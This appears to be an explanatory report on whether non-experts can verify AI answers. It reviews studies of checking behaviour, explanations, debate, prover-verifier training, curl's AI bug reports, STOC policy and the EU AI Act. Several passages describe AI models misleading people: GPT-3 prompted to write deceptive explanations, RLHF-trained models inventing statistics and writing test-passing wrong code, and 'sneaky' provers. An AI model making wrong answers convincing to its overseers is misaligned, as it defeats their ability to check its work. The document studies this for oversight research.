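People who didn't check often gave reasons that fit the cost model. Some used AI only for fun, so a mistake would do them little harm. Others trusted it, or felt that checking defeated the purpose. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another checked at first but came to trust the AI more over time. That is reasonable if the early checks went well and the later questions are similar, but accurate answers about recipes are weak evidence that answers about tax will be accurate.

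### How often people open the sources

Browsing records suggest that people open cited sources far less often than these answers might imply. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, people clicked on one of the summary's sources in about 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to end their browsing session on a results page with a summary than on one without (26% against 16%).

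People usually had a link to open. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, an earlier account of the same data, 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three sources, so they may have missed a few clicks.

The 1% figure is consistent with people answering the survey truthfully. If a quarter of people opened a source after one summary in 25, that alone would produce clicks in 1% of visits. Many searches also don't need a check, because little depends on the answer.

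*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 37,561 people who searched *The Washington Post*'s site in late 2024. A randomly chosen group saw an AI answer above the usual results, with links to up to five articles. The AI answer raised the share of searches that led to a click on a cited article by 14 percentage points, while clicks on the usual results fell by 21 points. But people search a newspaper's site to find something to read, and Lee and colleagues point out that a reader may click for more detail rather than to verify the answer.

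People can also check an answer without opening its links. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people opened while answering six factual questions. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question, with links, and was wrong half the time. A button below it opened a web search. The chatbot had linked to only about 1% of the ordinary web pages people opened. People who checked mostly searched for themselves, so counting clicks on citations can miss a lot of checking.

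Participants differed greatly in how much they checked: 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions, and 63 never did. Participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong. Those who trusted chatbots more checked less. Participants checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but that belief was a poor guide to the chatbot's mistakes, because it also led them to reject right answers.

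Visiting more ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, probably in part because Yazan and colleagues chose questions with misleading search results, where a quick search is unlikely to catch an error. For example, one question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The answer is a tigress, but the chatbot relied on search results and answered the malaria mosquito, which is a kind of animal rather than an individual. The participants also knew the extension was tracking them and earned a small bonus for right answers, so they may have checked more than they would at home.

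### Accepting code unread

Programmers have more knowledge to check with, but the time spent checking adds up. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that programmers using Copilot, an AI coding assistant, spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. Newer coding agents also ask permission to take actions, such as running a command or reading a file, whose effects may never appear in the finished code.

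Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use such agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. Knowing about a danger therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make people check for it. Perhaps the people who use agents most hear about more problems and also get tired of approval requests.

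Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most permission requests are probably harmless, so checking each one is less useful. Plans come up less often and determine much more of the work, so it makes sense to read them more carefully.

People who build software without reading the code often run only the easiest check. *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding* (2025) followed 19 students and found that nearly two thirds of their recorded actions were trying out the program. But 92% of those trials tested common uses, and only 2% tested unusual cases. None of the students wrote or ran a unit test, a small program that automatically checks one part of the code.

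In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, 36% of the quality-control habits practitioners described amounted to accepting code without checking it, and another 18% to believing that the code worked. These are shares of habits, so they don't measure what share of people skip checks.

### Making the check cheaper

If people skip checks because checking takes effort, an easier check should reduce *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction in five experiments with 731 people. Many earlier studies had found that explanations didn't reduce overreliance.

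Each person saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one was real. An AI suggested an exit and was usually right about 80% of the time, roughly as often as people working alone. Some people saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. This second group could check the answer by following the route, without solving the maze.

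The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, but made no clear difference on those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Anyone can solve the smallest maze at a glance, so following the route saves almost no effort. The researchers had expected the route to help on the middle size too, and suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough.

The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as when they saw no route at all. The words contained the same information, but checking them meant tracing every step by hand. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw that version, but the result suggests that overreliance isn't inevitable when an error is obvious.

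In a further experiment, people relied less on wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a check that always works is worth ten cents per maze with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. Money wasn't the only motive, though, because the highlighted route had also helped in the first experiment, which had no bonus.

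These results support the cost model, but they concern only effort. Everyone knows a route can't go through a wall, so any participant who decides to check will be able to. A larger bonus wouldn't help the person with the supply contract judge the refund clause. It might persuade them to pay a lawyer, which is a different check that costs more and is much more likely to catch the error.

### Noticing an error and acting on it

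The cost model assumes that a person who catches an error then avoids the loss. Avoiding the loss takes a further step, as an experiment on teaching videos illustrates. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with university degrees and teaching experience to rate 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as accuracy and pacing. The raters first scored the videos alone. Then they saw an AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each score, and could change their own.

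The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones. They told the experts that the AI could make mistakes, but not that they had planted any. They kept only errors that someone could detect by watching the video, without outside knowledge. The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those off by two.

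Even when told directly to verify and given the evidence, the experts missed more than half of the errors. They did worse when they lacked knowledge of the subject. One video on cell division put the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, a mistake that was already in the original video and wasn't one of the 26. The AI caught it, but in the first round all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they didn't know enough to judge it. The experts' field was teaching, and they may have been novices in biology.

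The experts changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was right. An expert who rejected a bad score could simply keep their own, so the 21% isn't evidence that they ignored errors they had caught. But they had room to improve when the AI was right, because their first ratings on the scores that the researchers hadn't altered were off by an average of 0.87 points. They mostly agreed with the AI in these cases but usually kept their own ratings, so judging an AI's answer is a separate step from changing a decision because of it.

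After catching an error, novices have a harder time finding the right answer than these experts did, because they usually have no answer of their own to keep. If the returns page lists 30 days, the shopper can use that number. But if someone finds that a court case cited by an AI doesn't exist, they still don't know what the law is, and finding out may take much more work than the check did.

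## Can an AI's answer be delivered in a form that a novice can check?

The shopper could check the shop's returns page, but someone asking about their own deposit may have little beyond what the AI gives them. An AI can add things such as reasons, links and a second opinion on request. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer.

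An AI that has solved a maze can draw its route for people to trace, as in the maze experiments. But suppose hospital software reports that a patient has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and lists the factors that counted most: a fast pulse, a high temperature and the patient's age. The patient can confirm every item and still not know whether they have sepsis, because someone with flu could have the same list. Judging whether the factors indicate sepsis takes the same knowledge as making the diagnosis.

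Fok and Weld reviewed earlier experiments covering 29 tasks. They judged that the AI's explanation let people verify its answer in five of these, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either could alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the tasks themselves, presumably knowing the results, and may have classified some borderline cases in their theory's favour.

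Highlighting a passage that supports an AI's answer can be enough for a reader to check one answer but not another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that sentence in an encyclopedia, anyone who trusts the encyclopedia can check the answer by reading the sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the review's praise for the special effects, that passage isn't enough to check the answer, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

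Even a maze route doesn't help with every question about the maze. For example, a valid route to one of three exits doesn't show that this exit is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help, since people could compare the lengths. But people would still have to trust that no shorter routes exist, which is a "there is none" claim.

When an explanation does allow a perfect check, its value depends on what the person can do after rejecting an answer. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person working alone is right with probability *p*, together they are right with probability *a* + (1 − *a*) × *p*. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, an AI that is right only 10% of the time raises a person's accuracy from 50% to 55%. A novice who could never find the answer alone has a *p* of 0, so they end up with as many right answers as if they had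 accepted everything, but they learn which answers not to act on.

### Adding reasons and links

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested how explanations and sources affect people's judgement. They gave 308 American adults yes-or-no questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. An AI called Theta answered each question and was wrong half the time. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither.

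| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% |

When people saw only the answer, they did worse than chance, rejecting more right answers than wrong ones. This was because of the choice of questions, as the wrong answers were the ones that sounded plausible. Adding explanations made people less likely to reject any answer, right or wrong. People rejected wrong answers more often than right ones only when they had sources, and then by just 3 to 5 percentage points.

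An explanation can still raise accuracy by making people agree with an AI that is usually right. If the rates in the table held for an AI that was right 80% of the time, people would be right on 58% of questions with nothing added, 66% with explanations, 65% with sources and 69% with both. But they would be right on 80% if they accepted every answer. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, also stresses that it is hard to help people judge an AI that is usually but not always correct.

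Adding an explanation to a wrong answer also reduced how often people wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 65% of the time to 28%.

The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, so the results are probably better than people would get from the faulty citations described earlier. Of the 308 people, 189 never opened a link. People who opened a source rejected 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Since people chose whether to click, some of that difference may reflect how careful they were.

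Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Theta's explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader needs no knowledge of geography to notice that 213 is only about half of 430. People rejected 30% of the self-contradictory answers and 17% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. A contradiction is therefore a useful warning, but people still accepted most of the answers that had one.

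Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, looked for ways to make errors easier to see. They first had 19 undergraduates judge AI answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. These students could often solve the problems themselves, so they had less to gain from the reasoning than a novice would.

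Zhu's team then used small AI models in place of human readers, which let them test many more cases. More accurate models generally didn't write reasoning that made their errors easier to spot, and often the errors were harder to spot. Rewriting the reasoning as numbered steps or in simpler language gave mixed results, although non-programmers in the marketing experiment seemed to benefit from seeing the AI's method as separate steps. Adding doubtful wording to the models' lowest-confidence answers didn't help much, because their confidence was often a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

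New information did help. For maths, the team compared each solution with other solutions to the same problem and marked where they disagreed. On one set of problems, this raised a model's checkability score from 0.74 to 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For factual questions, marking the claims that a stronger AI had judged false also helped. A novice can imitate the maths method by asking the same question in several new conversations and looking for conflicts.

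### Wrong answers that look right

People can recognise a good argument for the answer to some puzzles they couldn't solve, but an AI can also write an argument for a wrong answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's minds more often than honest ones (*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, 2025).

An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), describes the experiment. Each of 1,192 Americans rated how true 20 headlines or trivia statements seemed, saw a verdict from the older model GPT-3, and could then revise the rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. When a wrong verdict came with a reason, it did more to strengthen belief in false headlines and weaken belief in true ones. Skill at resisting a tempting first answer didn't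 reliably protect people. Honest verdicts may have changed fewer minds partly because more people already agreed with them.

Danry and colleagues found that people could still check an explanation's logic to some extent, as they gave less credence to explanations whose conclusion didn't follow from the reasons. In one example, the AI supported a false headline about an organisation announcing an event by describing the organisation's planned bus tour. A reader with no background knowledge can notice that the bus tour isn't the event in the headline. If the AI had invented an announcement of that event, the reader would have had to look it up.

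The earlier version also contains an accidental example of how hard this is. It lists "The black box in a plane is black" as a true statement and labels the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive.

The researchers asked GPT-3 for those deceptive explanations. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary training can produce misleading answers without anyone asking for them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate an AI's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI learns to write answers that this second model rates highly.

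Wen's team had 35 people judge answers to questions about long passages. They had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The table shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted from the same model before and after the model had this kind of training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
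|---|---|---|
| Reading, rewarded by a model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, rewarded by a model of general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but approval can rise even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose an AI gets 50 of 100 questions right, and its judges accept all the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, for a total of 70. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept to 65%, they approve 82 or 83, though the AI still has only 50 right. When the AI can't find the right answer, it can gain more approval only by making a wrong answer look right, so the training strengthens whatever makes wrong answers convincing to these judges.

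In the reading task, the trained models invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because people in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after training they could pass all of the student's three to five tests. They were also harder to read, and the students made more mistakes despite spending slightly more time on them.

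When Wen's team instead rewarded the models for being right, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. This is good evidence that the weak judging caused the problem, rather than training in general. The models were small and are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But developers can most easily reward correctness on tasks with answer keys or tests, and on other tasks they rely more on a judge's opinion.

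### Asking a second AI

A second AI can criticize the first one's answer. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw an AI's criticisms. A person can easily check a criticism of a summary by comparing the criticized sentence with the original text, but a novice can't settle an objection about insolvency law that way.

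Bigger models write better criticisms, but their answers are also harder to criticise, according to earlier work cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A novice with only a weak critic may therefore not learn of any flaw in a strong model's wrong answer.

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable AIs defend different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A judge who hears only one side may never learn of a decisive objection to it, but the opposing debater has a strong incentive to raise one.

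The early experiments mostly used questions about a story that the debaters could read in full and the judge could not. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people who had limited time with the text. In 2023, Michael and colleagues had people debate before human judges. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing from a single adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, and human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one.

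These are large gains, but the judges lacked access to the story rather than expertise. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that each quotation was real, so the judges got evidence that any reader could weigh. In later experiments where AI judges saw everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge directly.

More recent experiments come closer to a novice's situation. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Reading a debate made them 6.9% more accurate, while talking to a single AI adviser made them 1.3% less accurate.

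In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They made sure that about half of the participants started with a false belief about the subject. Each participant picked one of two statements, read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then picked again.

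With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which defended the false statement half the time, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate clearly helped people move away from false beliefs. But random guessing would score 50% on average, and with only about 90 people in the debate group, it could easily have produced 57.6%.

The people who were most confident after reading a debate were right more often. Among everyone who read one before any group discussion, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. This is encouraging because novices' doubts are usually a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong.

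Weighting votes by confidence raised accuracy further, to 65%. Small-group discussion added nothing, although it had helped with the card puzzle. This was probably because nobody in these groups could demonstrate a fact about mirror life to the others.

A novice could also let another AI judge the debate, but this doesn't reliably work. In the same study, reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but cut that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judge did 6.3% better when two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. A joint conclusion is easier to follow, but if both advisers make the same mistake, neither will point it out.

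Carro and colleagues also cite a finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A good AI will often be better at this than a novice. The debaters also need evidence to show the judge. A debate about the deposit might at least bring out a fact the client hadn't thought to mention, such as the supplier's separate account, even if the client still couldn't tell which AI was right about the law.

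### Training for a weak checker

Developers can also train an AI to write solutions that a less capable reader can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems, using a large model to write solutions and a much smaller one to check them. They repeated these steps for several rounds:

1. The small model learns to predict which of a set of solutions are right.
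2. The large model practises two roles. As a "helpful" writer it earns rewards for right solutions that the checker finds convincing, and as a "sneaky" writer for wrong solutions that the checker finds convincing.
3. The new wrong solutions join the checker's training material, so the same tricks stop working in the next round.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. A model trained only to get the right answer wrote solutions that became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people made nearly twice as many errors judging them as they did on solutions from a less heavily trained model. After training with the small checker, the model solved more problems than it had at the start, and people judged its helpful solutions about as accurately as its original ones.

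This training raised the model's accuracy only half as much as training for right answers alone would have, a loss that Kirchner's team calls a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the model's accuracy at about 60%, compared with about 80% after training for right answers alone.

Kim and Lee propose using one model to find the answer and another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The first model was right on 57.0% of problems and the rewritten solutions were right on 56.9%, while a single model trained to do both jobs was right on only 22.3%. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

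Wen's team and Kirchner's both trained a model to convince a weak judge, but got opposite results. Kirchner's team also used the right answers in training, so the model trained to be helpful got no reward for a convincing wrong solution. Their judge also kept learning from the solutions that had fooled it. When Kirchner's team rewarded a model only for convincing the judge, the model could learn to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, especially in early rounds and with smaller judge models.

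The method also needs a checker that isn't too weak. With a checker a ten-thousandth of the large model's size, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to follow. In one of OpenAI's example problems, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. A sneaky solution gave Shawna's age as 3 times 5, which made her father 75 instead of 45. Anyone who can multiply can find that mistake by rereading the problem. Clearer writing alone can't make an answer about insolvency law as easy to check, and developers have no answer key to train with for most such questions.

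### Could a wrong answer have come with the same material?

These formats differ in how much a novice still has to judge:

| What comes with the answer | What the novice still has to judge |
|---|---|
| A full route or calculation | Whether each step follows rules they know |
| A quotation with a link | Whether the passage supports the answer, and what else matters |
| A specific criticism | Whether the flaw is real, and whether there are others |
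| A debate | Whose evidence holds up |
| A list of factors | Whether the factors add up to the answer |
| Fluent reasons with nothing to test | Everything they had to judge before |

Fluent reasons and lists of factors mostly raise a novice's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, because an AI can supply them almost as easily for a wrong answer. Suppose 80% of an AI's answers are right, and it gives persuasive reasons for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Seeing persuasive reasons should raise a novice's confidence in an answer from 80% to only 82%. If the AI can instead quote a passage that clearly supports the answer for 90% of its right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones, a novice who reads the passage and confirms that it supports the answer should be 97% confident.

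Training an AI for approval makes this kind of material less informative, because the AI learns to produce it for wrong answers too. Training the AI against a checker that keeps learning can make the material more informative, but only where someone already knows the right answers.

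## Which uses of AI can be given to novices?

The same AI answer can be safe for a novice to use in one job and dangerous in another. It depends on what check is available, who runs it and what happens if an error gets through. A use suits a novice when five things are true:

1. A check exists that can tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. The check takes only knowledge that the novice has.
3. It covers the errors that matter, including those that are hard to see.
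4. The novice will actually run it.
5. If an error gets past the check, the novice can undo the damage, and the cost falls on them rather than on someone else.

Asking AI the question about the deposit isn't suitable for a novice, because checking the answer well takes a lawyer's knowledge. The discount calculator is suitable once the owner has tried it on old receipts and a few returns. An online shop isn't suitable, because trying out the site doesn't reveal security holes, and the customers would bear much of the loss.

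Some of these conditions matter more than others. If a mistake is minor, easy to undo and harms nobody else, a novice may need no check at all. Someone who asks an AI what to plant in a window box risks a few dollars' worth of seeds. But when a mistake could kill someone, even a check that catches 90% of errors may not be good enough.

When a use of AI is unsuitable for a novice, the novice can often change it instead of giving it up. For example, working on a copy of a photo folder makes mistakes easy to undo, and testing an app with invented customers keeps real people's data out of it.

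### How many errors get through

Let *e* be the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. The error rate among the answers that the novice accepts is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The top line is the share of all answers that are wrong and get accepted. The bottom line adds the share that are right and get accepted. In the table below, the weak checker has the same catch and false-alarm rates as the teaching experts who looked for planted errors in an AI's video ratings.

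| AI's error rate | Checker | Wrong among accepted answers | Right among rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strong (*c* = 90%, *f* = 5%) | 1.2% | 33% |
| 10% | Weak (*c* = 44%, *f* = 10%) | 6.5% | 67% |
| 10% | At chance (*c* = *f*) | 10% | 90% |
| 1% | Strong | 0.1% | 85% |
| 1% | Weak | 0.6% | 96% |
| 1% | At chance | 1% | 99% |

Making the AI more reliable can help a novice more than checking its answers does. An AI with a 1% error rate and no checking leaves fewer errors than one with a 10% error rate checked by a novice who catches few of its errors.

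However, rejections become less informative as the AI improves. Out of 1,000 answers with a 1% error rate, the weak checker rejects about 103, of which 99 are right. Discarding them all makes sense only if the harm from acting on a wrong answer is more than about 22 times the benefit of a right one. With a 10% error rate, the harm only has to be more than about twice the benefit. A checker who learns that 24 out of 25 alarms are false may also start to ignore them.

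A novice with a reliable AI should therefore treat a doubt as a reason to look further, not as proof that the answer is wrong. About 4.3% of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the accepted ones. Paying an expert to review only the rejected answers would catch 4 or 5 of the 10 errors for about a tenth of the cost of reviewing everything.

Checks may also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves. If Wei is right that developers can most easily train AI on tasks that are easy to check, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that easy checks miss. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, but a strong check becomes weak. The error rate among accepted answers then falls only by about half, from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the AI makes a tenth as many errors.

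Novices usually don't know an AI's error rate, but on some jobs they can estimate it. *LLM's Verification Problem* (mochenyang, 2026) describes an AI that has to find one number in a particular table in each of a million PDFs. Checking an answer takes as long as finding the number by hand, but it takes patience more than expertise, so a novice could check 300 answers chosen at random. If 1% or more of all the answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be less than 5%. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, although thousands of the numbers could still be wrong, and the novice wouldn't know which.

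### Eight uses

| Use | Suitable for a novice? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A formula in their own spreadsheet | Yes | They can work out a few rows by hand and correct the formula later |
| A formal proof | Yes, if experts have vetted the statement | A proof checker tests every step, but not whether the statement means what people think |
| A translation to send | Yes for everyday messages, no for contracts | Translating it back shows changed facts, but not tone or legal effect |
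| A question about symptoms | To prepare for an appointment or seek help sooner, but not to decide against help | They may leave out the fact that matters, and a missed emergency can be fatal |
| Whether a contract protects a deposit | To find questions for a lawyer, but not to decide whether to sign | They can read the clause, but don't know what could override it |
| A court filing | Only if a lawyer reviews it | Looking up cases exposes invented ones, but not a bad argument |
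| A public web app that takes payments | Only if someone who understands security reviews it | The app can work perfectly and still expose customers |
| A security report to a software project | Only if they can show the flaw and explain why it matters | Volunteers have to check whatever they send |

Novices need to check even a spreadsheet formula again when the data changes. A formula that adds up rows 2 to 50 gives the right total today, but if the list grows to row 60, it may leave out the last ten rows without showing an error. The novice can catch this by adding up the list by hand and comparing the totals.

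mochenyang goes further than the table and argues that really checking a translation means translating the text again. That seems too strong, since anyone who reads Slovenian would notice that the letter to the landlord was rude. But a sender who doesn't read the language wouldn't notice, so whether novices can use AI for translation depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The sender would only have to apologize for a clumsy message to a holiday host, but could be bound for years by a mistranslated contract clause.

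If an AI assessing symptoms wrongly tells a patient to see a doctor, the patient loses an afternoon and takes an appointment someone else could have used, but if it wrongly tells them to stay at home, they may be treated too late. A novice can therefore follow advice to seek help without being able to judge it, but needs much better grounds for following advice to wait.

### When someone else has to do the checking

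The model for deciding when a check is worthwhile assumed that the same person would do the checking and suffer from any mistake. Someone who sends AI output to strangers may do neither, so no check will seem worthwhile to them.

This happened to curl, a free program that moves data across the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The pressure* that it runs in phones, cars and kitchen equipment, with perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project offered rewards for reports of security flaws, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg attributes the fall partly to a flood of invented AI reports and partly to worse reports from people.

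Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include a report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened. LWN, a news site about free software, describes how he tried to stop such reports. A form that made people declare any use of AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could come back with a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little better, but not well enough, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

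Then the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April 15% to 16% of reports were real vulnerabilities again, but that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. People working on Firefox, Python, the Linux kernel and many other projects told him they had seen the same trend. In October he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that every recent report had involved AI to some extent.

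More accurate reports did not reduce the work. Each one takes hours or days to process, and Stenberg notes in his slides that the better ones take longer. During one week in October, curl received about 10 a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. At four hours each, they would keep five people busy full-time.

Many AI-generated bug reports for curl now include a reproducer, a set of steps or a small program that triggers the problem. A working reproducer shows that the bug is real. But deciding whether the bug is a security risk requires knowing how people use curl, and AI is still poor at that.

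In November, a scanning service run by Anthropic, which curl had asked to join, sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five (11%). Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently tightened its definition of a vulnerability, which probably lowered the 11%. Still, a novice who ran the reproducers might have concluded that about 40 of the claims were right.

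A good check before sending would save the maintainers a lot of work. Suppose 15 of every 100 reports describe real vulnerabilities. If the senders caught 90% of the false claims and wrongly dropped 5% of the real ones, the maintainers would get about 23 reports, 14 of them real. But few novices could run a check that good, since even experienced reporters struggle to tell a bug from a vulnerability.

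curl has tried to spread the checking among more people. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked for reports of low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities to be made in public, where anyone can help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw. The project also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time. Stenberg suspects that some contributors send long AI-written explanations because they don't understand the change their AI agent made.

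Academic conferences have a similar problem. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For 2027, the conference limits each author to five papers, names the authors on each paper, and makes all submissions public. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must say how.

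Each paper also needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The video moves some of the work back to the author, who can no longer submit a paper in the time it takes to generate one. It tests whether the author understands the result, not whether the result is right, so a novice with a correct, machine-checked proof could fail. That is reasonable for a conference where people come to discuss the work, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a theorem is true.

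The rules haven't prevented a surge. The committee had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, perhaps many more without limits, and STOC's public list has 1,665. That is about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members, even if only one member reads each paper. We don't know how many there would have been under the old rules.

### What the law requires of the person checking

When an employer uses AI to rank job applicants, many of the AI's mistakes harm the applicants. Under the EU's AI Act, organisations that use AI for purposes the Act classes as high-risk must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", as set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*.

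The article doesn't say whether competence means knowing the software or knowing the subject, or how to measure it. A recruiter who knows what a job involves may notice that the AI has ranked a strong candidate last, even without understanding how the software works, while someone who has taken a course on the software but knows nothing about the job probably wouldn't.

Firms often point to an organisation chart and assume that is enough, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. A chart shows who has the authority to overrule the AI, but not whether they would notice a mistake. A firm could test this by mixing cases with known errors into the person's work and measuring how many of the errors they catch and how often they flag correct answers as wrong.

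The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new deadlines as 2027 and 2028, depending on the system. The EU delayed the duties partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

The amendment also weakened a broader duty covering ordinary uses of AI at work. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills to make informed decisions about using AI. They now have to take measures to support AI literacy, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An employer could therefore meet this duty by offering a course, even if some employees still couldn't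 judge the AI's output. None of these duties protects someone who asks a chatbot about their own deposit.

### Checking as the scarce resource

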